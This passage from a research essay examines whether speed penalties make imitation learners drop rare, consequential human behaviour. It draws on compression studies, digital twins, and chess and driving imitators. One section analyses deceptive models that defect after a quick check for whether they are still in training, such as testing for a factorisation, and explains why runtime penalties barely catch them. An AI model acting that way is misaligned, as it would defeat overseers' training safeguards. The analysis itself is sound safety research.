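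Other results suggest that most of the reasoning text wasn't needed. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses the crudest penalty, cutting answers off at a limit, and attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor training methods rather than to the penalty. With better training, it shortened outputs by over 70% and still beat the accuracy of earlier methods. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve grade-school math problems with 90% less reasoning, but that accuracy collapses once answers are shorter than the model needs.

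Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to where computation helps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that giving more tokens to harder questions doesn't match where longer reasoning improves accuracy. When the researchers rewarded length, later increases in length tended to come with repetitive reasoning. In the worked example's terms, some hard answers use a million units without recovering anything.

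These models are rewarded for correct answers, so any shorter way of reaching the same answer is an improvement. An imitator has to reproduce the person's answer even when it is wrong, and there may be no short way to reach a mistake that came from a long chain of thought. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how runtime penalties work than of how much they would reduce an imitator's accuracy.

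### How rarity comes in

In the worked example, the full model and the shortcut were assumed to take equally long programs. Suppose instead that the full model needs 600 additional bits, the equivalent of 75 characters of plain text, to describe when and how the person deliberates. It saves 5 bits on each hard answer, so it makes up for them after 120 hard answers. If one answer in 10,000 is hard, that takes 1.2 million answers. After the first million, the shortcut is still ahead by about 107 bits.

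| How common the hard answers are | Answers needed to repay 600 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 120 million |

Rarity matters a great deal here, but running time hardly matters. Of the 607 bits that the full model has to overcome under the logarithmic penalty, only 7 are for computation, and the other 600 are for program length. A learner that ignored running time and only preferred short programs would leave out the deliberation for nearly as long. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, recovering it would take twice as long, about 2.4 million answers, because that prior counts the 600 bits twice.

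A fixed runtime penalty per unit may delay the point at which the learner picks up deliberation, even if it is too weak to remove deliberation outright. At 1 millionth of a bit per unit, the net gain from each hard answer falls from 5 bits to 4, and the learner needs 1.5 million hard answers to pick up the full model. At 4 millionths, the net gain is only one bit and the learner needs 6 million. The delay is longest in absolute terms for the rarest behavior.

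Nobody knows how many bits a real person's deliberation would add. It might add very few if she uses the same kind of reasoning that the model already needs for her other answers, or far more than 600 if her judgment in such cases depends on an experience or value that shows up nowhere else.

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) gives an example in which the training data contain no instances of the rare case. A model predicts the movement of balls bouncing in a box, and during training each ball collides only with its near neighbors. The shortest program checks every pair of balls for a collision. A faster program checks only neighbors and works just as well until the balls start to mix. With 100 balls there are 4,950 pairs, but only 300 neighboring pairs if each ball has six neighbors. A speed penalty therefore favors the program that will fail later. Hubinger grants that a more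 varied training set, with plenty of mixing, would correct this. A simplicity prior favors the right program here because the general rule happens to be shorter, but it works against the full model of the person who deliberates, because that model is the longer one.

The rarity of hard answers can also affect when training stops. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese suggests giving a model little computation at first and increasing the amount until it performs well enough. But the shortcut model in the worked example is within 0.0005 bits per answer of the full one. If an excess of 0.001 bits counted as good enough, training would stop before the model had enough computation to deliberate. If the hard answers were a hundred times as common, the excess would be 0.05 bits and training would continue. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* criticizes a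 similar proposal because "acceptable" performance is a fuzzy condition that more than one kind of model can meet.

### Whether people think longest when most is at stake

Linking computationally demanding behavior to *consequential* behavior requires another premise, that people think longest when the most is at stake. This seems plausible as a tendency. Most people spend longer choosing a house than a sandwich, and an imitator that chose both as quickly as a person chooses a sandwich would probably do worse on the house.

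However, there are many exceptions. A pilot's decision to lower the landing gear is vital but takes almost no computation to predict. A chess problem in the newspaper may occupy someone for an hour even though nothing depends on it. In the example of the two flats, counting the bus journeys was easy and pivotal.

The premise also has to be about the computation needed to *predict* the person, which can differ a great deal from the time she takes to decide. A manager may agonize for a week and then do what everyone expected from the start, so a model that uses little computation loses no accuracy. A doctor may recognize a rare disease at a glance because of twenty years of experience that would take a lot of computation to simulate. One way to test the premise is to give an imitator extra search and see whether the decisions that improve are the ones that affect the outcome.

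Hubinger points out that the brain has a lot of memory but performs sequential steps very slowly, so it operates under something like a strong speed prior. He suggests that a learner with a similar preference might therefore be good at modeling people, which counts in favor of speed penalties for imitators in particular. If so, much of what people do, including much that matters, may take little enough computation that a learner would still reproduce it under a moderate penalty.

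Amplification also changes the calculation, because it splits long deliberation into short pieces. If a tree of 121 people shares a million units equally, each person uses about 8,300, well under a cap of 100,000 per answer. But if each unit is penalized at a fixed rate, splitting the work doesn't reduce the total penalty. The person at the top also has to decide how to split the question, which could itself require long thought.

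### Too mild or too harsh

A runtime penalty might exclude hostile hypotheses because a hostile model must do everything an honest imitator does plus some extra computation, such as checking whether it is time to depart from the person's behavior. But this extra computation may be tiny compared with the computation needed to predict a person, so a penalty mild enough to keep a model that reproduces the person's deliberation may be too mild to exclude the hostile model.

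How serious this is depends on what the hostile model does. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes two kinds. One has a simple goal of its own and works out again in every episode that it should behave well for now. The other has the intended task built in and only runs a quick test for whether it is still in training, such as looking for the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor. The post argues that a speed penalty works well against the first kind, but that the second is barely slower than an honest model.

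To compare them in the worked example, suppose replanning takes 1,000 units at every answer, and the quick test takes one unit and runs once every 10,000 answers. The additional runtime over a million answers is as follows.

| Penalty | Person's deliberation | Charge for replanning | Charge for the quick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of total running time | Kept | 3.4 bits | About a millionth of a bit |
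| Price of 1 millionth of a bit per unit | Kept | 1,000 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Price of 10 millionths of a bit per unit | Lost | 10,000 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Cap of 2 million units per answer | Kept | None | None |
| Cap of 1 unit per answer | Lost | Impossible | Impossible |

The dilemma is therefore worse with some hostile models than with others. A fixed penalty of 1 millionth of a bit per unit of runtime leaves room for deliberation and would outweigh even a 900-bit advantage in description length for the replanning model. The logarithmic penalty does little against either kind, because even a model that took twice as long as the honest one would lose only one bit. The model that uses the quick test escapes every penalty that leaves room for deliberation. If its description were one bit shorter than the honest model's, the fixed penalty would need 10 billion answers to cancel that advantage.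 *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* expects this model to be slightly longer than the honest one, which would help, but that is an argument about simplicity and would hold without a runtime penalty. The argument is also less convincing if the honest model has to describe a whole person while the hostile one can work out her behavior from general knowledge.

Memory makes the problem worse because a model might work out a plan once, store it, and look it up afterwards. Hubinger points out that the penalty then applies only to the lookup, so the replanning model becomes close to the quick-test model. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* therefore recommends against building systems that carry memory from one episode to the next.

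The two caps in the table show why Colognese prefers a penalty on average computation (the average-case speed prior) to one on the maximum (the max speed prior). A maximum high enough for the hardest task leaves spare computation on every easier one, and a hostile model can use it without exceeding the limit. In the worked example, a routine answer takes one unit and would leave 1,999,999 to spare. An average counts every unit, whichever task the model uses it on. Colognese defines misbehavior so that it never improves measured performance, so a misbehaving program wastes computation. He acknowledges that the fastest program that performs well might still be deceptive if the search didn't include an honest equivalent. He also warns that too strong a penalty can lead a model to use less computation than the task needs.

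Hubinger doubts that anyone can find the right setting for the speed penalty. If the penalty is very strong, the winning model is a lookup table that memorizes the training data and fails on everything else. Avoiding this requires a substantial preference for short programs as well, and it is hard to know what balance between speed and simplicity would exclude hostile models. One possible solution he sees is to count the logic gates in the circuit that would compute the model's answers. That number reflects both speed and simplicity, but there is no particular reason to think it gives them the right balance.

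A more basic objection is that a penalty may not reach the part of the system that makes the decisions. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) considers a model that searches internally for a method of answering. Suppose a slow method takes 1,000 units of computation to find and 500 to run, while a fast method takes 5,000 to find and one to run. The slow method takes 1,500 units in total and the fast one 5,001, so a penalty on total computation favors a model that uses the slow method. Hubinger adds that quick searches will probably tend to find simple programs, which he considers more likely to be deceptive. Christiano's post also mentions training tasks on which honesty would take the least computation. He says the tasks would have to be hard enough for this to work, and that no existing proposal meets this requirement. Hubinger still thinks that, on balance, some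 preference for speed would probably increase safety, though it might reduce performance.

Reducing the penalty on hard problems, as Xiang and colleagues did, would protect the person's deliberation, but it would also let a hostile model plan under a smaller penalty while working on those problems. The model might even make easy questions look hard, since the penalty depends on how often it succeeds. Colognese describes a similar trick for networks that can stop early once they have an answer. A deceptive program could get more time by putting off one key detail until it had worked out everything else.

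## Whether learners get rare behavior wrong most

Most experiments on rare behavior use models with limited data, training time or parameters, rather than models penalized for using computation. These experiments can still show whether a learner that has to leave something out tends to leave out rare behavior, regardless of its value.

### Skills learned in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a mechanism that would concentrate errors on rare cases in any trained network. The paper assumes that prediction draws on many separate skills, such as recalling one fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Learning the most frequently used skill first reduces the average loss fastest. A network that has learned *n* skills should therefore have the *n* most frequently used ones, and all of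 its excess loss should fall on cases that need the others.

They also assume that the *k*-th most common skill is needed in a fraction of cases proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), which is a power law. The remaining excess loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^α. This would explain why the average loss of large networks falls smoothly even if the networks learn each skill suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, with α set to 0.4. Each subtask asks whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. Networks with more data or neurons solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least common. A network that had learned only the 100 most common subtasks would answer about 97% of cases correctly, including lucky guesses, and its average excess loss would be only 0.065 bits. But it would be guessing on the other 400 subtasks,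 the rarest of which comes up about once in 17,000 cases.

The pattern is less clear in real text. On about 10 million tokens, the Pythia language models had almost no loss on most tokens, and tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. This measurement doesn't separate excess loss from the floor, so it doesn't show whether the excess is concentrated on those tokens. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as the models grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several skills contribute to each of these predictions, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to drop the assumption of separate skills.

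Later accounts revise how long skills take to learn more than the order in which they are learned. In the original model, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so with α at 0.4 the 100th most common skill takes about 630 times as long as the first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino" model in which skills are learned one after another, so the rarest still comes last, but the 100th takes only 100 times as long as the first. However, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several accounts in which the order also depends on prerequisites. If so, a learner might quickly pick up a rare behavior that combines things the person does all the time. Such a behavior would also add few bits to a description of her.

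This mechanism applies to rare situations, not to rare responses to common situations. An imitator needs only enough examples, and no new skill, to learn that the insurance clerk refers 10% of ordinary-looking claims. A thousand claims would be enough to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point.

### What compressed models lose

Compressing a network shows what it loses when its capacity shrinks. Pruning sets some of its weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers 30 times at each level of pruning and compared them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

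| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. Hooker and colleagues then picked out the images that the pruned networks usually classified differently from the unpruned ones. Even the unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of these correctly.

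When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. So the affected images were often difficult or ambiguous, and rarity may have been only a small part of why they were affected.

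A more recent experiment isolates rarity better because it counts only questions that the intact model answered correctly. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways, including random noise, removal of layers, pruning and quantization. They counted how often each answer appears in a public collection of training text. The damaged models retained more common answers more often, with a median rank correlation of 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. The correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model just had to look up in the prompt, which suggests that frequency protects stored knowledge in particular.

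Damaged models also tended to replace the right capital with one that was more common in the text. This happened in 62% to 100% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. An imitator with the same tendency would replace a person's unusual choice with a more typical one, and the result would look normal.

Two other factors had more influence than rarity, though. The share of ability that survived differed by 0.17 between the most and least common quarters of answers, by 0.33 between the tasks that the intact model held most and least securely, and by 0.42 between choosing from a list and writing an answer twice in a fixed format. A common behavior that requires an exact form may therefore be more fragile than a rare one that doesn't.

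In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) found a similar effect of rarity in small models. They asked 27 quantized language models to define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the usable models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed on 20% to 67% of the words they had defined correctly at higher precision. Eight models in this size range were also tested on common words. All eight lost more of the rare words than the common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

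After quantization, the models still used the rare words fluently, but one that had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe." Perplexity, which is computed from the average log loss, was a poor guide to how many definitions a model had lost. It rose by 47.6% in a model that lost 43.6% of its definitions and by 44.7% in one that lost only 3.6%.

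The problem might disappear with size, since most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) warns that tolerance of compression at one size is not good evidence of tolerance at another.

### When obscure facts survive better

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked questions about famous and obscure subjects. The models were always more accurate on famous subjects, but under most settings they lost a larger proportion of their correct answers about those subjects. Removing 5% of one model's layers, for example, eliminated 19% of its correct answers about the most obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. The pattern was less consistent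 on a second set of questions.

Wang and Bagci's explanation is that Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the subject, while the frequency of the answer seems to matter more. Among facts about capitals, the capital's frequency predicted which facts survived compression even with the country's frequency held constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival once the capital's was held constant. Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues didn't restrict the comparison to facts the model had known before compression. That applies to some of the measurements, but the 19% figure counts only answers that were right before compression.

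The distinction between subject and answer could still explain the whole result. A model may get an obscure person's occupation right by guessing "politician", and a damaged model can still make that guess. If so, an imitator would be fairly likely to copy a person correctly in a strange situation when she responds in a usual way. It would be most likely to get her unusual responses wrong, because a damaged model replaces them with more common ones.

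### Capacity is not running time

These experiments are imperfect evidence about the effects of a runtime penalty. Pruning and quantization reduce what a network can store, but an input still passes through the same number of layers. Recalling an obscure capital also takes no more steps than recalling a famous one. The loss of rare facts is therefore more consistent with a limit on storage than with a limit on computation.

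Removing layers is a closer substitute because it shortens the computation. In Wang and Bagci's experiment, rare answers were also less likely to survive layer removal. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, answers about obscure subjects survived more often than answers about popular ones, by up to 53 percentage points in one model. So even the closest substitute gives mixed evidence, at least when rarity is measured by the subject's popularity.

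There are some signs that damaged models lose behavior more easily when it takes more steps. In all 20 of Wang and Bagci's comparisons, addition became more fragile with each extra number, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. But long sums are probably also rarer in training data than short ones, so these results don't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of rarity.

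Penalizing runtime during training could also have a different effect from cutting layers from a trained network. Cutting layers removes the same computation for every input, while a penalized learner that can vary its effort could keep computation where it recovers the most bits. A better test would train imitators with equal storage but different limits on the number of computation steps. The training record would need to include common behavior that takes long computation and rare behavior that takes little.

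### Rare sequences from a known source

Nobody knows the true probabilities of a person's behavior, so it is hard to tell an imitator's errors from human variability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using a language model as the demonstrator. They trained it on 1.5 million sentences and had it write new ones, whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They then trained other models on a million of the new sentences and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 more.

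The learners gave the new sentences too little probability on average, as any imperfect learner would, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence. The shortfall also grew as sentences became rarer, which is more informative, but sentence length may explain part of this trend. Longer sentences are usually less probable, and small errors at each word add up over more words.

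As the training data grew to 30 million sentences, the error shrank and then leveled off. The error was also larger when the source was more predictable. If the same were true of people, a very consistent person's rare departures from habit might be especially hard to learn.

When LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences with up to 30 random edits, the learner gave heavily edited versions *more* probability than the source did. The probability missing from rare but proper sentences had gone to nonsense that the source would almost never write, rather than to common sentences. So the same model both missed some of the source's behavior and added behavior of its own.

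The learners in this experiment were from the generation of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were tiny by current standards. Later work on distilling a large model, the teacher, into a small one, the student, finds similar problems. *TAID* (2025) reports that small students have particular difficulty with extremely rare words. Training shortcuts cause some of this difficulty. To save storage, developers often record only the teacher's most probable next words, and *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that this gives the student a poor signal when the right word is too rare to be on the list.

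The choice of loss also matters. Many developers now train students on the *reverse* KL divergence, which exchanges the roles of teacher and student in the formula. If an imitator of the insurance clerk never referred a claim, its loss would be infinite under the usual divergence but only 0.152 bits under the reverse one. The reverse divergence instead severely penalizes behavior that the student adds to the teacher's. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) found in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* that students trained this way produce less varied output and match the teacher poorly on its less likely words.

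Distillation can also make a student produce rare behavior too often. In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters gave more and more probability to unlikely words as training went on, while a student with 8 billion did not. The increase occurred only when the training signal was limited to the teacher's most likely words, and it was worse with longer responses. Too little capacity can therefore make a student either drop rare behavior or add it, depending on how developers train it.

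### Imitations of actual people

Studies of simulated people usually measure how much answers vary from one person to the next. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of those outcomes.

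The twins missed the averages as well as the extremes. Their average answer differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was significant on 105 outcomes. Personal information also added little accuracy. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, on a scale where random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they imitated. Twins of people with moderate political views were more accurate than twins of people with stronger ones.

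Even an imitator with enough capacity can show too narrow a spread, because any system that gives its best guess varies less than the people it predicts. If the best possible guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the real answers, they have half the spread. An imitator can avoid this by drawing its answers at random from well-calibrated probabilities, but then it will match the individual less often. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, which favors guesses near the middle of the likely range. They got their best results overall at the setting that always picks the model's most probable output.

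Simulated answers spread out more when the model has better information about each person. A new version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* simulated 1,052 Americans with Claude Opus 5.5. The standard deviation of the simulated survey answers was 70% of the human figure when the model had only demographic facts, and 87% when it had a two-hour interview and survey answers. Errors in the averages also fell, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. An older model, GPT-4o, showed little narrowing of the spread even with demographic facts alone.

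In the same study, a smaller model achieved a lower average error than Claude Opus 5.5 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The researchers trained the smaller model on other participants' choices in five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Its average error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for Claude Opus 5.5 with the same interviews and surveys.

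Other simulations come close to the real distribution of answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average total variation distance of 0.061 on opinion surveys, which means that about 6% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real proportions. That is a good fit for most purposes, but a simulation can fit this well and still miss rare answers. If 4% of people choose an option and the simulation never does, the distance could still be as low as 0.04.

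All of these results concern variation between people, and a group of imitations can have the right spread even if each one misses the rare things its own demonstrator does. Behavior over time is more informative. In a game of repeated choices between two options, Asano and colleagues compared how much each person lost through poor choices with the loss implied by their model's predictions. The correlation was 0.84, so the predictions distinguished good players from bad ones, but the real players' results varied more than the predicted ones.

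There is also evidence against a general narrowing. In their first paper on the model Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had it play psychological games by itself, using its own earlier choices as the record. In one game, some people repeat whichever choice was just rewarded, others plan ahead, and many do some of both. Centaur's simulated players covered the same range.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, got worse results from the same kind of test. Their main example was a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reverse after 50 rounds. The demonstrator was a simple learning rule of the kind psychologists use to model people. Centaur predicted the rule's next choice better than the language model Centaur was made from. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted to the reversal less well than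 that language model, and in some runs it never switched.

Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict well and still fail in this way. Suppose a player chooses one option for 55 rounds, then the other for 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets only the switch wrong in 99 predictions. But if the model generated its own choices, it would repeat the first one forever. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for developing theories that also held for people. However, in the task it used, each choice was independent of the last and players got no feedback, so there was never a reason to switch.

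## Whether the errors fall on the steps that matter

Getting rare behavior wrong does little damage unless that behavior strongly affects the outcome. To test whether it does, researchers need to measure how much an action matters separately from how often people take it. Board games allow this because a strong program can estimate how much each move changes the chance of winning. Driving simulators allow it too, because researchers can observe whether the car arrives or crashes.

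### Imitators that play worse than the people they copy

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the moves of online chess players. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow range of ratings. Ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. The Maia networks correctly predicted up to about 53% of moves, while programs built to find the best move matched the players' choices at most 46% of the time.

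Prediction has improved since then. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that, on a shared test set, the original Maia networks predict 51.6% of moves and their latest successor, Maia-3, predicts 57.1%.

Networks trained to imitate strong players can predict their moves well and still play much worse than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the Maia chess network for players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play clearly below their average level, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. Networks that imitate top Go players also fall short, reaching only a middling expert level. The abstract of the published version (2022) gives occasional blunders as an example of how imitators play worse than the people they imitate.

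The Maia networks trained on the weakest players, however, seem to play better than the people they imitate if they mostly choose the most likely move. Players make different mistakes, and these average out when a network learns from thousands of people.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) measured the gap by having their imitator, Allie, play thousands of online games against people. Allie learned from 91 million games and tried to play at each opponent's level. It performed like a player rated 1134 against players rated about 1100, but like one rated only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Against opponents rated above 2400, it scored 11.1%, compared with the 50% expected in an even match.

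An imitator can lose games this often even when its average excess loss is very small. Suppose one position in 20 contains a tempting move that loses a piece. The person avoids it 98% of the time and the imitator 90%, and their move probabilities match in all other positions. The excess loss is 0.074 bits in those positions and 0.0037 bits per move on average. In a 40-move game with two such positions, the imitator makes at least one of these mistakes 19% of the time and the person 4%.

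### Search held close to the human policy

If imitators lose because they miss what people work out by calculation, letting them calculate should help. Jacob and colleagues tested this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations before choosing a move. It needs two networks trained on human games, one to predict the next move and one to predict the result. Each round of search, called a playout, goes as follows.

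1. Starting from the current position, the program gives each possible move a score and follows the move with the highest one. It does the same for the opponent's reply, and so on.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet explored, the second network predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
3. The program updates the average predicted result of every move along the path.

After 50 playouts, the share of playouts that each move received becomes its new probability. The score in the first step is

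score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the move's average predicted result so far, *P* is the probability that the imitator gives to it, *n* is the number of playouts that tried it and *N* is the number that tried any move in that position. The constant *c* sets how closely the search stays to the human policy.

Suppose *c* is 2 and the program has run 16 playouts from some position. Twelve tried a tempting capture (*P* = 0.6) that turned out to lose a piece, so its *Q* is −0.5. Four tried a quiet retreat with *P* = 0.2 and *Q* = 0.1. The capture now scores −0.13 and the retreat 0.42, so the next playout tries the retreat. A brilliant move that almost no human would consider, with *P* = 0.001, gets a bonus of only 0.008 and will probably never be tried. The search therefore mostly reorders the moves that people find plausible.

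The table shows how this affected the Maia network for players rated 1900 to 1999. The losses are in bits, assuming the published figures use natural logarithms.

| Value of *c* | Human moves predicted | Log loss (bits) | Score against the network without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 2.077 | |
| 10 | 53.6% | 2.062 | 72.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 2.052 | 79.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 2.046 | 88.0% |
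| 1 | 53.8% | 2.082 | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 2.206 | 94.4% |

Average log loss is a very poor guide to how well an imitator plays. At *c* = 2, search improved the loss by only 0.032 bits per move but scored 88%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 350 rating points. A runtime penalty above roughly 0.0006 bits per playout would cancel that improvement in loss and remove the search. At *c* = 1, the loss was almost the same as without search, yet the searching version scored 92%.

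In the last row, the version that played best was the worst at predicting people, so playing strength is also a poor guide to how well a program imitates them. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against human players, so their results don't show which setting best reproduces the demonstrators' strength.

With only 50 playouts, search also sometimes doesn't try the move the person made and gives it probability zero, which would make the log loss infinite. Jacob and colleagues therefore calculated the log losses from a smoothed version of the policy, not from the version that played the games.

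McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Jacob and colleagues attribute that drop to the search settings, which were those of a standard chess engine. With suitable settings, search improved prediction for every group they tested, and more so for stronger players. The largest gains were 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. In professional Go games, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%.

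Jacob and colleagues also studied Diplomacy, a game of shifting alliances in which seven players move at the same time. They used a version without conversation. Their program considered up to 30 likely actions per player and maximized

expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where π is the program's policy, τ is the imitation of human players and λ is the price of departing from it. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored about 1.4 times as much against six pure imitators. At λ = 0.001, it predicted people less well but had the highest average score in a mixed group of eight programs, 32.9% compared with 7.9% for pure imitation.

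The Diplomacy result is weaker evidence about errors at pivotal steps, because the program played better without predicting people any better. It may simply have improved on human play. The penalty D(π ‖ τ) allows this because it is the reverse KL divergence, which does little to stop a program from dropping things people do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* later extends the approach to programs that train by playing against themselves.

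### Calculating when people would think

We can learn more about pivotal steps from search when the program can vary how much it searches. Allie predicts how long a person would think about each move, and its predictions correlate at 0.70 with actual thinking times. Zhang and colleagues used these predictions to set the number of playouts, so that Allie searched more where a person would think longer. They compared this version, which averaged 50 playouts, with one that always used 50.

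| Allie's method | Human moves predicted | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 2136 |
| 50 playouts for every move | 55.9% | 2318 |
| 50 on average, more when people think longer | 55.9% | 2528 |

Moving the same amount of computation to the positions where people think longest raised Allie's rating by 210 points. This supports the premise that strong players think longest when the most is at stake, at least in fast chess games. Search may have made Allie stronger in ways unrelated to imitating people, but it also brought Allie's results close to those of the players it was meant to match. The share of human moves that Allie predicted correctly hardly changed.

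*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which predictions improve. Carlson left Maia-3 unchanged and used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probability in each position. A small network then learned to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using these evaluations. To isolate the effect of the engine, Carlson also trained the small network on the same games without the evaluations.

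The evaluations reduced the log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The network without the evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, even though it was trained on additional games by elite players. Scarce data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, although a full imitator might learn more from the same games than a small network attached to a fixed imitator.

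The reduction was 41% in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. One would expect this if imitators fail where people calculate. But the figure overstates the benefit because it counts only positions where the player avoided the mistake. Any method that moves probability away from mistakes will tend to improve predictions in those positions and worsen them where the player makes the mistake. Carlson reports that the evaluations made predictions worse where "the human deviated", apparently from good play. The overall reduction of 3.4% for players above 2800 is a fairer measure because it includes both cases.

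A clean record of rare behavior, such as elite play, is also hard to get. Before Carlson removed them, computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the moves in the data for players rated above 3000, so an imitator trained on the unfiltered data would mostly have imitated machines.

Carlson repeated the experiment in Go. Search made almost no difference for amateur games but reduced the log loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for those from 2025. Most of the older games were played before professionals studied with strong Go programs, so memorized computer moves probably don't fully explain the improvement.

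An imitator may not need to search when it makes a decision. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network on games by an engine that searched before each move. The network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles without searching. Much of the calculation can therefore be done in training, if the training data contain enough of its results. Maia-3 also predicts people's moves better without search than Allie does with it.

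### A driver who repeats her last action

Imitators can fail at important steps that require almost no computation. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, studied imitators that learn to drive from video. A driver's action is nearly always the same as it was a fraction of a second earlier, so an imitator can predict well by repeating the previous action, as in the game of repeated choices that Namazova and colleagues described. When predicting what a driver will do at a red light, such a "copycat" is wrong only at the moment the light turns green, but if it is driving the car itself, it stays stopped indefinitely.

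Wen and colleagues give a rough condition for when learning favors the copycat. Suppose the driver changes course in 2% of the frames, and the copycat has a squared error of 1 in those frames and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.02. If a careful imitator that watches the road has an error of 0.03 in every frame, training favors the copycat because its average error is lower. Weighting the course changes five times as heavily raises the copycat's total to 0.10 but the careful imitator's only to about 0.032.

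Their method finds these frames automatically. It first trains a small network to predict each action from earlier actions, without images. Frames where this network makes large errors are likely to be changes of course. The method then gives those frames more weight when training the real imitator.

The test used CARLA, a realistic simulator of city driving, on the benchmark's most crowded streets. The imitators learned from a rule-based program, not a person. The table gives the share of trips each imitator completed, with the car's speed either shown to it or hidden.

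| Training method | Speed shown | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and earlier images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| The same, with extra weight on changes of course | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| The same, with extra weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| The same, with repeated extra weight on errors | 3.0% | 10.0% |

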